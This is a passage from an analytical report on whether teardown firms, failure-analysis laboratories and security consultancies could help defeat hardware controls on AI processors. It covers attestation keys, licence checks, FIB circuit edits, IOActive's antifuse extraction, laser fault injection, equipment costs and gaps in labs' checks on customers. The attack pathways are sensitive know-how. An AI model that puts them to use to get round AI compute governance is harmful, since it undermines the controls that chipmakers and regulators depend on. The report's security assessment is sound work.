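Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone in late August 2023 without saying how powerful the processor was. On 4 September, TechInsights gave Reuters a report that identified the processor as the Kirin 9000S, which the Chinese company SMIC made on a 7 nm process, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). The finding attracted attention because the United States had tried to keep China from making chips this advanced.

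TechInsights said it had done the initial analysis of the Kirin 9000s in 24 hours. It could work this quickly partly because it had older chips for comparison. The die measured 107 mm², 2 per cent more than the earlier Kirin 9000, and had features that the analysts associated with SMIC. Its structures were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than TechInsights had seen at 5 nm. The analysts measured the spacing of the transistors and lowest wires and concluded that this was SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, known as N+2. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*, a study by TechInsights' competitor Yole Group, also attributes the chip to this process.

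TechInsights' later report, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*, came closer to an invasive attack. It gives electrical measurements of transistors in one of the chip's processor cores. Analysts normally make such measurements by stripping away the wiring and touching the transistors' contacts with extremely fine needles. A commercial firm can thus make electrical contact with transistors on a 7 nm chip, while the smallest process at which a university has extracted a key is 20 nm. But a processor cannot run without its wiring, so the needles can measure how a transistor behaves but cannot pick up data the chip was processing.

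### TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend processors

A more disputed case involved Huawei's Ascend series of AI processors. On 22 October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported that TechInsights had found an Ascend 910B made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which US sanctions barred from supplying Huawei. heise online's *Surprise* reported that TechInsights had bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down the processor.

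The story initially relied on anonymous sources who described an unpublished report. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that TechInsights declined to comment and that Huawei said it had "never launched the 910B chip". However, TSMC took the finding seriously enough to tell the US authorities, according to *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024).

On 25 August, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the newer Ascend 910C and confirmed that it had examined the 910B in 2024. Notebookcheck reported that the 910C also contained TSMC dies, along with older high-speed memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC did not deny this, but said the die was the same one analysed in October 2024, not a more recent or advanced product.

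That contradicted Tom's Hardware's earlier article *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which said the 910C had nothing to do with TSMC. Photographs alone might not have settled the matter. An enthusiast's pictures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* show that the 910B has fewer cores than the original Ascend 910, but the article could only call SMIC the 910B's alleged manufacturer.

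A teardown can show who made a die, but not how the buyer got it. The claim that Huawei used shell companies came from other reporting, and estimates of the number of chips range from two million to nearly three million. Governments could still use teardowns to check AI chips, for example to see whether a processor sold as Chinese contains a restricted foreign die. One sample might be enough to expose a violation, though it would not show how widespread it was.

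### Nvidia's processors and the smallest nodes

TechInsights has published several analyses of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, one of the two generations on which Nvidia's location tool provides attestation. It took its sample from a Supermicro server. Its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a package with eight stacks of memory and two processor dies. Each die is nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure (the reticle size).

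TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025), released in May, covers the layout of one of those dies. The firm also advertised a more detailed study, *nVIDIA Blackwell GB100/GB102 Digital Floorplan Analysis*, with summaries of the functional blocks, a gate count and a memory analysis. Its *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025), released in November, presents an electron-microscope study of the transistors and wiring.

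A customer could therefore buy much of the work for the first stage of an attack on a Blackwell processor. The floorplan might narrow the search for the block that holds the keys, and the process report would help a FIB operator prepare. TechInsights' descriptions of these reports do not mention a circuit diagram of Blackwell's security block. A customer might be able to commission one, since SemiAnalysis offers custom teardowns of data-centre chips, but asking for the security block would reveal more about the customer's intentions than asking for a floorplan.

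Both firms now analyse chips made on newer nodes than Blackwell's. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) covers a 3 nm graphics die from an Nvidia desktop computer, and TechInsights' *Technical Report* (2026) covers the 3 nm processor die in the same package. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) lists a teardown of Panther Lake, an Intel processor made on the 18A node, which Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* places in the 2 nm class.

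Node names are a poor guide to the size of an attacker's target. SMIC calls its process for the Kirin 9030 a 7 nm technology, yet the lowest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, which is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake. STEEL Team and colleagues found that Intel still fits far more transistors into the same area. The wires also get larger in higher layers. In the Kirin 9030, they repeat every 38 to 44 nm in the next three layers, every 80 nm or more above that, and every 4,600 nm at the top. A signal that passes through one of the upper layers is therefore a much easier target for a FIB operator than the node name suggests.

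Intel's 18A also makes laser attacks harder because it moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, where the metal would block much of the laser's path to the transistors. An attacker might have to remove some of that wiring without cutting power to the circuit under study. TSMC plans to use the same arrangement for high-performance computing, so future AI processors may have it.

### Photographing a full-sized AI processor

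No publicly described analysis of Nvidia's chips includes a complete reconstruction of a processor. A rough calculation shows how much imaging a reconstruction would take. The largest die a standard lithography machine can print is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Suppose a die of that size has 14 wiring layers, as the Kirin 9030 does, plus a layer of transistors. Suppose also that analysts want about eight pixels across each repeat of the finest wiring pattern, and that one electron microscope captures an average of 10 million pixels a second, including the time it takes to move between pictures.

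| Layers | Number | Pixel width | Days per layer | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors and four finest wiring layers | 5 | 4 nm | 62 | 310 |
| Middle wiring layers | 8 | 10 nm | 10 | 79 |
| Thick top layers | 2 | 100 nm | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Imaging the whole die would take about 390 days on one microscope, or 39 days on ten. At one byte per pixel, the images would fill about 340 terabytes. The 62 days for a fine layer is not far from the 45 days scaled up from Courbon's measurements. If a microscope with 91 beams worked 91 times as fast, it could image the die in just over four days.

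The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the pixel width would cut the microscope time to a quarter, but the analysts might miss narrow gaps between wires. Taking separate pictures of the vertical connections between layers could nearly double the time. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's chips also has different dimensions from SMIC's. Still, the calculation suggests that microscope time would not stop a state or large company.

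Preparing the sample could be a greater obstacle, because one mistake in delayering a die more than 3 cm long could destroy part of a layer before the analysts photograph it. Software would also have to trace billions of connections with very few errors, since one false connection in a security circuit could mislead the attacker.

At the same speed, photographing all the layers of one square millimetre would take about 11 hours, so an attacker with a floorplan showing where to look could cut the work from a year to a day.

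### What a dead chip can reveal

Even perfect pictures of every layer would not show a key in volatile memory, which keeps data only while it has power. SRAM, a common type, stores each bit as one of two electrical states in a small group of transistors. The transistors and wires look the same in either state, and analysts cut the power, which erases the data, long before they reach the transistors.

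However, the processor has to get that key from somewhere each time it starts. It might receive the key from another chip, read it from fuses or calculate it from a stored secret. A circuit diagram could show which method the designers chose and where an attacker should look next. The university experiments showed that analysts can sometimes read flash memory and fuses, though doing so destroys the chip.

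Some secrets are part of the chip's layout. In one kind of read-only memory, the presence or absence of a transistor or connection sets each bit, so an analyst can read the contents from a picture. Designers can also build a fixed number into the logic. Because a manufacturer prints the same layout on every chip of a given type, extracting such a secret from one dead sample could produce a class break. An attacker can also search the programs in read-only memory for a software flaw that can be exploited on every chip of that type.

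### Reverse engineering and chip-layout law

US and EU law give teardown firms considerable freedom to study chips. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a chip layout the exclusive right to copy it, but lets others reproduce the layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate it. A company may also use what it learns in its own original layout. The EU's 1987 directive on chip layouts ("topographies") has similar exceptions.

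These exceptions apply only to rights in the layout. A company that builds what it finds may still infringe a patent, and extracting or copying a chip's software may infringe copyright. A sales contract or non-disclosure agreement may also forbid reverse engineering.

The layout laws also do not distinguish between a customer who wants to check for patent infringement and one who wants to find an attestation key. Photographing the chip can be legal in both cases, so a laboratory could do the early part of an attack legally. If the second customer then defeats a control that the law requires, other rules could apply, including export controls.

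### China's ban on dealing with TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, China put TechInsights and its branches on its "unreliable entity" list. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reported that listed companies may not trade with China or make new investments there. The order also bars people and organisations in China from doing business with them, specifically including passing them data or sensitive information.

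China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused the companies it listed, which included TechInsights and a drone-defence company, of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese businesses. It did not specify which accusations applied to TechInsights. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) noted that the listing followed the report on the Ascend 910C. The timing and the accusation of helping foreign governments make the Huawei teardowns a likely reason for the listing.

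On 11 December 2025, despite the ban, TechInsights published *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), an analysis of the Kirin 9030 from a Mate 80 Pro Max phone. A teardown firm needs only a few samples, and a government would struggle to keep every unit of a mass-market phone away from one buyer. Nvidia would face the same difficulty if it tried to keep its processors away from a hostile laboratory.

The listing also prevents Chinese companies from openly hiring TechInsights or subscribing to its reports on Nvidia's chips. The listing does not name Yole Group or SemiAnalysis, and Yole sells its own analysis of the Nvidia GB10, with delayering, cross-sections and a floorplan. A Chinese company wanting to study an American AI processor could try either firm, work through a foreign intermediary or use a Chinese laboratory.

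## What company records show about contract failure-analysis laboratories

Contract failure-analysis laboratories can alter a chip and return it in working order, a service that a teardown firm's customers rarely need. The laboratory's customer is usually the company that designed or manufactured the chip and wants to find or correct a fault. Someone who wanted to disable a licence check in an AI processor would need a similar service but would lack most of the information that a designer brings.

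### Why chip companies pay outside laboratories

*2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the annual report summary of the Shanghai-listed laboratory company Wintech Nano (胜科纳米), makes the commercial case for outsourcing failure analysis. The best instruments are expensive, and a chip company may need them urgently while developing a product and then leave them idle. Experienced analysts are scarce. An outside laboratory can also be more neutral when the designer, manufacturer and packaging company might each be responsible for a fault. Wintech Nano has an interest in making this argument, but it has served more than 2,000 customers, so many companies seem to accept it.

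The laboratories delayer and image chips, as teardown firms do, and also locate faults in running chips. Analysts look for spots that give off heat or faint light, or watch how the chip responds to an infrared laser. The laboratories also offer nanoprobing, the measurement of individual transistors with fine needles. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* cites a paper on nanoprobing a 5 nm device, so the technique has been applied at one of the nodes used for current AI processors. Many of the laboratories also sell circuit-edit services.

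Some of these services cover only a small area. EAG Laboratories (2024), part of the international testing group Eurofins, offers to delayer a window up to 200 micrometres square. Covering the largest die a standard lithography machine can print would take more than 21,000 such windows, so the service suits a customer who already knows which part of the chip to examine.

### The companies and their customers

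Three of the main companies are Taiwanese: MA-tek, Integrated Service Technology (iST) and MSScorps.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Approximate US dollars | Growth on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-tek | NT$5.55 billion | $176 million | 8.5% |
| iST | NT$4.84 billion | $153 million | 11.4% |
| MSScorps | NT$2.18 billion | $69 million | 10.8% |
| Wintech Nano | RMB 530 million | $75 million | 27.5% |

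The figures for MA-tek and MSScorps come from company statements reported by Taipei Times (2026). Those for iST come from a financial data site, Stock Analysis' *Integrated Service Technology Inc. (TPEX:3289)* (2026), rather than directly from the company's accounts. The 2025 version of that page listed 913 employees at iST. At iST's revenue per employee, MA-tek would have about 1,150 staff and MSScorps about 450, but these estimates are rough because the companies do different mixes of work. Most employees at the three companies probably never operate a FIB.

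AI is already a large part of these laboratories' business. MA-tek credited its growth to demand for analysis of AI chips that cloud-computing companies design for themselves, and named Google and Meta as developers of such chips. MSScorps's customers include Nvidia, Apple, and the chip-equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research.

MSScorps, which works for Nvidia, also has laboratories in China, the United States and Japan. Its overseas sites brought in about 21 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and it expected their share to reach about 35 per cent in 2026. These facts do not show that its Chinese staff handle Nvidia's chips, but a government worried about leaks would want to know how MSScorps keeps its Nvidia work separate from its Chinese operations.

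Growth has not always brought higher profits. Wintech Nano's net profit fell by 24 per cent in 2025. MA-tek's also fell in the fourth quarter despite record revenue, according to Chen's *MAtek's testing business grows with AI-era chip complexity, but profits fall*. iST made an operating loss in early 2026 while it restructured, according to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan chip testing firm sheds power unit, pivots to AI validation*. A laboratory short of money might be more willing to accept an unusual order, though losing a large customer would also hurt it more.

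Wintech Nano has laboratories in Suzhou, Nanjing, Fujian, Shenzhen, Qingdao, Beijing and Singapore. About 88 per cent of its sales are in China, nearly all of them for failure and materials analysis. It puts its share of the Chinese market for those services at only about 8 per cent, based on an estimate by the research firm QY Research. A Chinese company that wanted to open an American AI processor would therefore have many domestic laboratories to choose from. Wintech Nano says that China's industry is still technically behind that of developed countries and that highly skilled staff are hard to find.

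Money for equipment is less of a problem. In April 2026 Wintech Nano planned to raise up to RMB 1.2 billion, more than twice its annual revenue, by selling shares. 胜科纳米's *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集资金使用可行性分析报告* (2026), a feasibility study for the sale, allots RMB 505 million to a new laboratory in Qingdao, RMB 473 million to expansion in Suzhou, RMB 172 million to a laboratory in Singapore and RMB 82 million to an AI system to help with analysis. In August the company removed the Singapore project from the share sale because overseas investments need lengthy approval, according to 胜科纳米's *关于2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案及相关文件修订情况说明的公告* (2026). It still intends to build the laboratory with other funds.

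### How small a circuit the laboratories can edit

EAG Laboratories makes the clearest claim. Its service page, *FIB Circuit Edit & Debug*, lists 28, 20 and 14 nm as examples and also advertises edits at "the single digit nanometer scale". In *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), the company said it had completed edits at 7 nm for customers still developing their chips, but it did not name the chips or say how many edits failed.

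The other companies' claims are less informative. Wintech Nano says it can analyze chips made on processes down to 3 nm and lists circuit modification as a service, but it does not say it can modify a 3 nm chip. iST advertises circuit debugging only in general terms. MA-tek and MSScorps attributed their growth mainly to demand for materials analysis and reliability testing, which is weak evidence of skill at circuit edit.

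Smaller companies also sell the basic service. ACS Material offers to cut and join metal lines and add contacts for probing, and advertises a way to open packages that leaves the chip working. In Japan, Eurofins FQL, which grew out of Fujitsu's analysis and quality departments, also modifies logic circuits.

Thermo Fisher Scientific sells one circuit-edit machine for 14 nm and above and another, the Centrios HX, for nodes below 7 nm. It also advertises the Centrios HX for chips with the newest type of transistor and buried power rails. These are advertising claims, not test results, but they suggest that laboratories can now buy better equipment than EAG had in 2020.

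### An ordinary circuit-edit order

If one wrong connection stops a prototype chip from working, the designer can edit the chip to test a correction before manufacturing a new version. The edit takes hours and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. EAG estimated that manufacturing the corrected version would cost $5 million to $10 million and take six to eight weeks.

The designer sends the laboratory some chips, instructions for the change and the layout file, which maps the shapes in every layer of the chip. Large processors usually sit face down in their packages, so the laboratory often prepares them by thinning the silicon and then works from the back. EAG Laboratories (2025) offers this preparation for packages that contain several dies, such as Nvidia's Blackwell.

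Next, the operator aligns the layout file with visible features on the chip, and navigation software guides the ion beam to the target. The operator then cuts the unwanted connection or deposits a new one. The machine is not fully automatic, and EAG stresses that the operator needs long experience to know when the beam has reached the right layer. A mistake can break a wire or join two that should be separate.

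The laboratory returns the edited chip for testing. If the correction works, the laboratory can make the same change to hundreds more chips, which the designer can give to software engineers or show to customers. EAG Laboratories reported in *How FIB Circuit Edit can help during chip manufacturing shortages* that clients increasingly use the service to rescue large numbers of faulty chips they would otherwise have scrapped.

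This shows that a laboratory can repeat an invasive change on a batch of chips, but a few hundred is far short of the 100,000 used to train a leading AI system. EAG's clients also had less to lose, because their chips were already faulty, whereas the owner of an AI processor would be risking a working one.

### What an attacker would lack

In 2020, EAG said the smallest hole the equipment could make was 100 nm wide, about three times the spacing of the lowest wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030. The company said it could still edit chips at any node if it found a spot with enough clearance around the target. A designer can search the layout file for such a spot, but an attacker without the file would first have to reconstruct that part of the chip from photographs. If the reconstruction were off by a few tens of nanometres, the cut could go through the wrong wire.

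The attacker would also have to identify the target. Designers know which signal is wrong, or can use the laboratory's instruments to look for abnormal heat or light. Those instruments would not reveal a licence check as a fault, because a check that stops a processor from running is working as designed. The attacker would still need a circuit diagram to find it.

The designer's permission is harder to fake. A company that bought an AI processor legally can prove that it owns the chip but does not own the design. A laboratory that asked only for a receipt would learn little about whether the customer had permission to alter a security feature. It would learn more by asking who designed the chip and contacting them. Laboratories that work for the designer have a strong reason to check. MSScorps, for example, could lose Nvidia's business if it helped a stranger modify an Nvidia processor.

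A stolen layout file would help an attacker with all of these problems. It would show where the wires run, make the licence check easier to find and let the attacker place an order that looked like a designer's. The operator would see coordinates and shapes, and might not realise that the wire being cut was part of a security circuit. To keep its controls intact, a chipmaker therefore has to protect its design files as carefully as the keys on its chips.

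### Confidentiality and checks on customers

In Wintech Nano's account, customers do most of the vetting. Before hiring a laboratory, they examine its capacity, quality and technical skill, and they expect it to keep their information confidential. The company's own checks on customers seem to be mainly commercial. It records their basic information and sets credit terms based on their finances, reputation and past dealings.

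Neither Wintech Nano's summary nor EAG's service page mentions proof of ownership, export compliance or a rule on refusing security work. The companies may cover these matters in contracts or internal procedures, and export-control law applies to them regardless. But neither document contains a public commitment to turn attackers away that a chipmaker or regulator could cite.

Confidentiality could also help an attacker, because a laboratory that promises to keep a customer's project secret may feel unable to ask the chip's designer about it. Those secrets can also spread to other laboratories. Wintech Nano sends out some work when it lacks the capacity or the right equipment, so a regulator tracing a suspicious order might have to follow it through several companies.

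In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported that a court in Hsinchu had ruled for another Taiwanese company, Phoenix Silicon International, in a case against iST over confidential technology. This was a first-instance ruling, and it is not evidence that iST misused a customer's chip.

### Little evidence of work against countermeasures

Cutting a wire to correct a prototype can require the same machine and movements as cutting one to disable a licence check. But a prototype's designer wants the edit to succeed, and can tell the operator where the sensors are, turn off protections and explain what the chip should do afterwards. Someone attacking a governed AI chip would lack this help, and the chip might have a protective mesh over its wiring or erase its keys when it detects a change.

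The companies' records do not describe a project in which staff had to defeat a chip's anti-tamper defences without the designer's help. An operator could have thousands of hours of experience with advanced-node chips and still trigger a sensor that a smartcard evaluator would have expected. The companies might do confidential security work, but their revenue and equipment are not evidence of it.

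An attacker might fill that gap by hiring a former smartcard evaluator to direct the operator. ENISA's rules already allow this division of labour.

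## What security consultancies and test-bench vendors can do and sell

Some security consultancies employ both the people who plan an attack on a chip and the people who run the ion beam. In 2024 one of them, IOActive, put five people on a project to read the protected memory of a small processor. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) gives their job titles, which include principal security consultant, semiconductor engineer and senior director of silicon lab services. A client could hire one such firm instead of finding a smartcard evaluator and sending them to a failure-analysis laboratory.

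### Consultancies, in-house teams and equipment makers

Consultancies such as IOActive, NCC Group, Texplained and Quarkslab sell their skills to clients, including companies that want their own products attacked. IOActive (2025) promotes this service by arguing that designers cannot completely check their own work.

Ledger Donjon is the in-house laboratory of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, devices that protect the keys to a customer's cryptocurrency. According to Ledger, the team builds its own tools and uses its attacks to strengthen Ledger's products. It also attacks chips that other wallet makers use and publishes the results. Ledger could gain customers if a rival's product looks unsafe, so its opinion of how much a flaw matters deserves more caution than its measurements.

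Other companies, including Keysight, NewAE, eShard and Alphanov, sell test benches or parts for them. Riscure, the Dutch laboratory that Keysight bought, tested chips for clients and sold the equipment for doing so. According to MergerLinks (2024), the seller was Vortex Capital Partners, a private equity firm, and the price was not disclosed. In 2020 Keysight listed Riscure's customers as governments and the chip, mobile payment, car and pay-television industries.

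Keysight still sells Riscure's bench, Inspector. In a press release of 30 April, Keysight (2024) named chip designers, government institutions and security test laboratories as likely users of Inspector. A government that wanted its own attack team could therefore buy equipment from a company that already sells to governments.

### What a bench automates

A fault-injection bench disturbs the chip at a chosen place and moment, records what happens and repeats the process, while a side-channel bench measures the same operation many times. A computer can run these repetitions, but someone has to prepare the chip and decide what to attack.

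Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* shows how the work divides between code analysis and laser testing. TROPIC01 is a security chip whose maker, Tropic Square, publishes most of its design. Two researchers wanted it to accept firmware without a valid signature. They read the published code and guessed that one error near the end of the signature check might be enough. They then opened the package and fired a laser at points across the die to map where a pulse disturbed the check.

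The researchers made this map on samples from Tropic Square that let them turn off the chip's laser detectors. With the detectors on, some of the same positions still worked, and a pulse could succeed without setting off an alarm. The project started on 23 December 2025 and had its first success on 26 January, less than five weeks later. A complete attack needed two successful faults and took about an hour on average.

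The team then spent a month trying and failing to reach the chip's most protected secrets, which sit behind a separate hardware barrier. Tropic Square did its own search and found a way through. Once the researchers knew an attack existed, they tried again and found one too. Their chip and skills had not changed, so a good team's month of failure was poor evidence that the barrier was sound.

Donjon has used lasers in this way for years. *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes how the team read a secret from a Microchip security chip with one laser fault. Microchip replaced the chip with a supposedly more secure model, which the team broke with two faults.

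### What the equipment costs

Published prices run from a few hundred euros to several hundred thousand dollars. The lowest figure below comes from the French WooKey exercise. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the price of a home-built laser, and The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* reports what Donjon said its laboratory cost. IOActive's technical paper *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) gives the ion-beam prices.

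| Equipment or service | Price |
|---|---|
| Electrical fault-injection rig | About €230 |
| Home-built laser system | Under €1,000 |
| Ledger Donjon's laboratory set-up | About $250,000 |
| FIB, to buy | Several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run |
| FIB, to hire at the University of Washington | $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff |

The two laser prices cover different setups. Donjon's figure is for a professional laboratory, while Kévin Courdesses built a cheap system for an attack described below and accepted several technical compromises to stay within his budget.

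Even so, cheap lasers could affect certification, because ENISA rates equipment mainly by its price. If evaluators moved a laser from the specialised class to the standard one, the same attack would score 4 points lower, although the skill needed to build the laser might add some of those points back.

Courdesses also published the details of his whole build. Restrictions on who may buy a commercial bench would therefore do little to stop a capable person from attacking simple chips with a laser. They might slow down a team that needed the precision of the best equipment.

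### Raspberry Pi's public test

Most clients keep the results of a security test private. Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, instead offered a prize to anyone who could break its new RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple processor for controlling other devices) that costs about a dollar. The company stored a secret value in the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which permanently keeps whatever the owner writes to it. Entrants in Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) had to bypass the check that stops the chip from running unsigned code, and then read the secret.

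The contest opened on 8 August 2024 with a $10,000 prize and a one-month deadline. Nobody claimed the prize in time, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Three judges, one of them independent, assessed the entries. The rules excluded people under sanctions or export restrictions and residents of Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other places, but not residents of China.

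Raspberry Pi had received four valid entries by the new deadline, according to its *Security through transparency*. The company had promised only one prize but paid all four entrants in full, a total of $80,000. It had also hired the firm Hextree to test the chip outside the contest, and Hextree found a fifth attack.

| Attacker | Method | Opened the package? | Fixed in the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
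| Aedan Cullen, independent | Cutting power to the memory at a precise moment | No | Yes |
| Marius Muench, University of Birmingham | Brief drop in supply voltage | No | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses, independent | Laser pulse through the back of the chip | Yes | Yes |
| Hextree, under contract | Electromagnetic pulses | No | Yes |
| IOActive | Imaging the memory with a FIB | Yes | No |

The RP2350 has circuits that detect sudden changes in voltage and halt the chip, but several of the attackers avoided or defeated them. Muench said his work took several months and included many dead ends, so the short descriptions in the table make the attacks look easier than they were. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its detectors, as well as the cost and difficulty of laser attacks.

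If the company had ended the contest after the first month, it could have announced that nobody had won. A chipmaker that advertises an unclaimed prize should therefore say how long the contest lasted and how large the prize was.

Raspberry Pi's second contest has been harder to win. In July 2025 the company offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the RP2350's encryption software. According to its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), nobody had won almost six months later, so the company removed one of the software's main defences. It later extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The company's own tests could distinguish an all-zeros key from an all-ones key, but could not narrow the search for a real key by much. These results suggest that careful design can make power analysis much harder, though there may also have been no winner because people with the right skills chose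 better-paid work.

Outsiders have also kept attacking the chip itself. In September, Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) reported that Ledger Donjon used a laser to re-enable the chip's debugging features and read the hidden secret. Hackaday did not say which chip version the team attacked, so the result does not show that the manufacturer's repairs failed.

### How IOActive read the memory

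Only IOActive's entry used a FIB. The RP2350 stores each bit of its one-time memory in an antifuse, a cell with an extremely thin insulating layer. Writing a 1 breaks down the insulation so that current can pass, while a 0 leaves it intact. The damage is too small to see with an SEM.

Engineers had therefore considered antifuses very secure. Synopsys, which designed this memory, advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack, and Skorobogatov had once made a similar judgement. A transmission electron microscope could show the damage, but a commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues just over $3,000 per specimen, and they estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

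Their own method, which did not require a picture of the damage, was to strip the chip down to the electrical contacts just above the memory cells and scan these with the ion beam. They kept the beam at very low power so that it imaged the contacts instead of cutting them. The beam leaves electric charge on each contact. If the insulation has broken down, the charge drains away and the contact looks bright; otherwise the charge stays and the contact looks dark. Failure-analysis engineers already used this effect, called passive voltage contrast, to find faults.

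The team needed two test chips and about three days in the laboratory to work out where the memory stored each bit. It then read a block of 4,096 cells in about an hour, not counting most of the sample preparation. In their white paper, Zonenberg and colleagues estimated that a skilled attacker starting from scratch would need one to two weeks to develop the method and then one or two days for each target chip.

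The machine time would have been affordable even for a client without a FIB. Hiring the University of Washington's machine and staff for eight hours a day, for the three days of mapping and one more day on the target, would cost about $11,700, or a little over half the prize. That figure excludes the specialists' wages, which could easily have been higher, and assumes that the university would accept the work.

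Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost) demonstrated" that it could extract the data. The cells share contacts in pairs, and a contact looks bright if either cell holds a 1, so a dark contact means both bits are 0, but a bright one leaves three possible combinations.

How much this matters depends on what is stored next to the key. If the neighbouring cells are blank, the image reveals the whole key, and IOActive thought this would be common in real products. If a random 128-bit key shares its contacts with other random data, about 32 contacts will be dark and 96 bright. In each bright pair, the key's bit is twice as likely to be a 1 as a 0. That leaves about 88 bits of uncertainty, or about 300 trillion trillion likely keys, far too many for most attackers to try.

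### The manufacturer's response

About a year after launching the RP2350, Raspberry Pi released a corrected version called A4. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the engineers fixed the other four flaws by changing only the wiring layers, which also hold the chip's permanent start-up code. Raspberry Pi stopped making the old version and withdrew the remaining stock from sale. Owners of the old chips could block two of the attacks by changing settings, but had no remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's.

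IOActive's attack still works on A4, because the weakness is in the memory cells. The company described the attack as painstaking and expensive. It recommended that owners store secrets by writing the opposite value into the other cell of each pair, so that every pair contains a 1 and every contact looks bright. An attacker might still use the FIB to alter the circuit and separate the two cells, so the company also advised owners to spread each secret over a larger block of data.

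The new version therefore blocked the cheaper attacks but not the one that needs an ion beam. The same might happen with a governed AI chip if its maker fixed software and voltage flaws first. Anyone trying to defeat the chip would then have more need of an invasive laboratory.

### How far the result carries

IOActive sent the company full details in September 2024, less than eight weeks after the contest opened. IOActive's team was small and private, and had no assurance of being paid. A state could easily assemble a larger team and wait much longer for a result.

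But IOActive chose the RP2350 partly because it was cheap, available without a confidentiality agreement, and had a large antifuse memory that the team could program itself. The team could write known patterns into test chips and look for them in the images. The owner of an AI processor may not be able to write to the memory that holds the manufacturer's keys, and each mistake could ruin a processor worth thousands of times as much as an RP2350.

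An attacker might avoid part of this problem by practising on cheaper chips. Synopsys sells its antifuse memory as a ready-made block for other companies' chips. If an AI chipmaker bought a block that was also used in an inexpensive product, an attacker could learn the block's layout from that product and save the AI processors for the final attempt.

The smaller node is also an obstacle, though perhaps not a decisive one. Raspberry Pi noted that IOActive had not tried its method on other nodes or other antifuse designs, but Zonenberg and colleagues expected it to work widely because the physics is similar. The repeating cells on the 40 nm RP2350 measured 571 by 438 nm. Cells on a 5 nm processor would probably be smaller, but not necessarily in proportion to the node.

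A greater limit is that the method destroys the chip, as reading flash memory with an SEM does, so it mainly threatens keys that many processors share. If a shared key decrypted the processors' firmware, the attacker could search the decrypted code for a flaw. Zonenberg and colleagues recommended giving each device its own key and noted that their attack did not let anyone run unsigned code on chips already in use.

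Laser attacks can leave the chip working, so Donjon's results are more relevant to someone who wants to keep using an AI processor. Donjon used a laser to reset the password on a Tangem wallet card that ran on a certified security chip. The flaw was in Tangem's own firmware, which the company cannot update on existing cards. In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Nilov objected on Tangem's behalf that the attack requires possession of the card, work on the chip itself, laser equipment and hardware expertise. That may reassure cardholders worried about theft, but a company with a warehouse of governed AI chips would already have the chips and could pay for the rest.

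### Permission and publication

IOActive attacked the RP2350 at the manufacturer's invitation. It reported its findings to the company first and waited until January 2025 to publish them. It then released the memory map and supporting software, arguing that other researchers should be able to test similar chips and that a determined attacker could reproduce the map in three days.

Donjon had no prize to claim from Tropic Square, but it reported its attack the day after the attack first succeeded and agreed to a publication date of 3 June 2026. It is withholding details of the later attack on the chip's protected secrets until a new version of the chip is available. Tropic Square confirmed that every production version was vulnerable and called the disclosure exemplary.

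The teams intended to publish these projects, and the projects' terms do not commit either team to treating confidential work the same way. A paying client might want the result kept from the manufacturer, and a consultancy that agreed would leave no public record of the attack.

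## What the public record shows about Chinese laboratories

A Chinese company that wanted to defeat the controls on an American AI chip would have good reason to use a Chinese laboratory, because the chip's manufacturer would be less likely to hear about the work. Wintech Nano and its competitors could provide instruments and operators, but the company would also need people who know how to attack a protected chip. Public records identify several Chinese laboratories that test chip security, but contain much less evidence of invasive skill at these laboratories than at leading European ones. This may partly reflect which foreign approvals the Chinese laboratories have sought.

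### China's version of the Common Criteria

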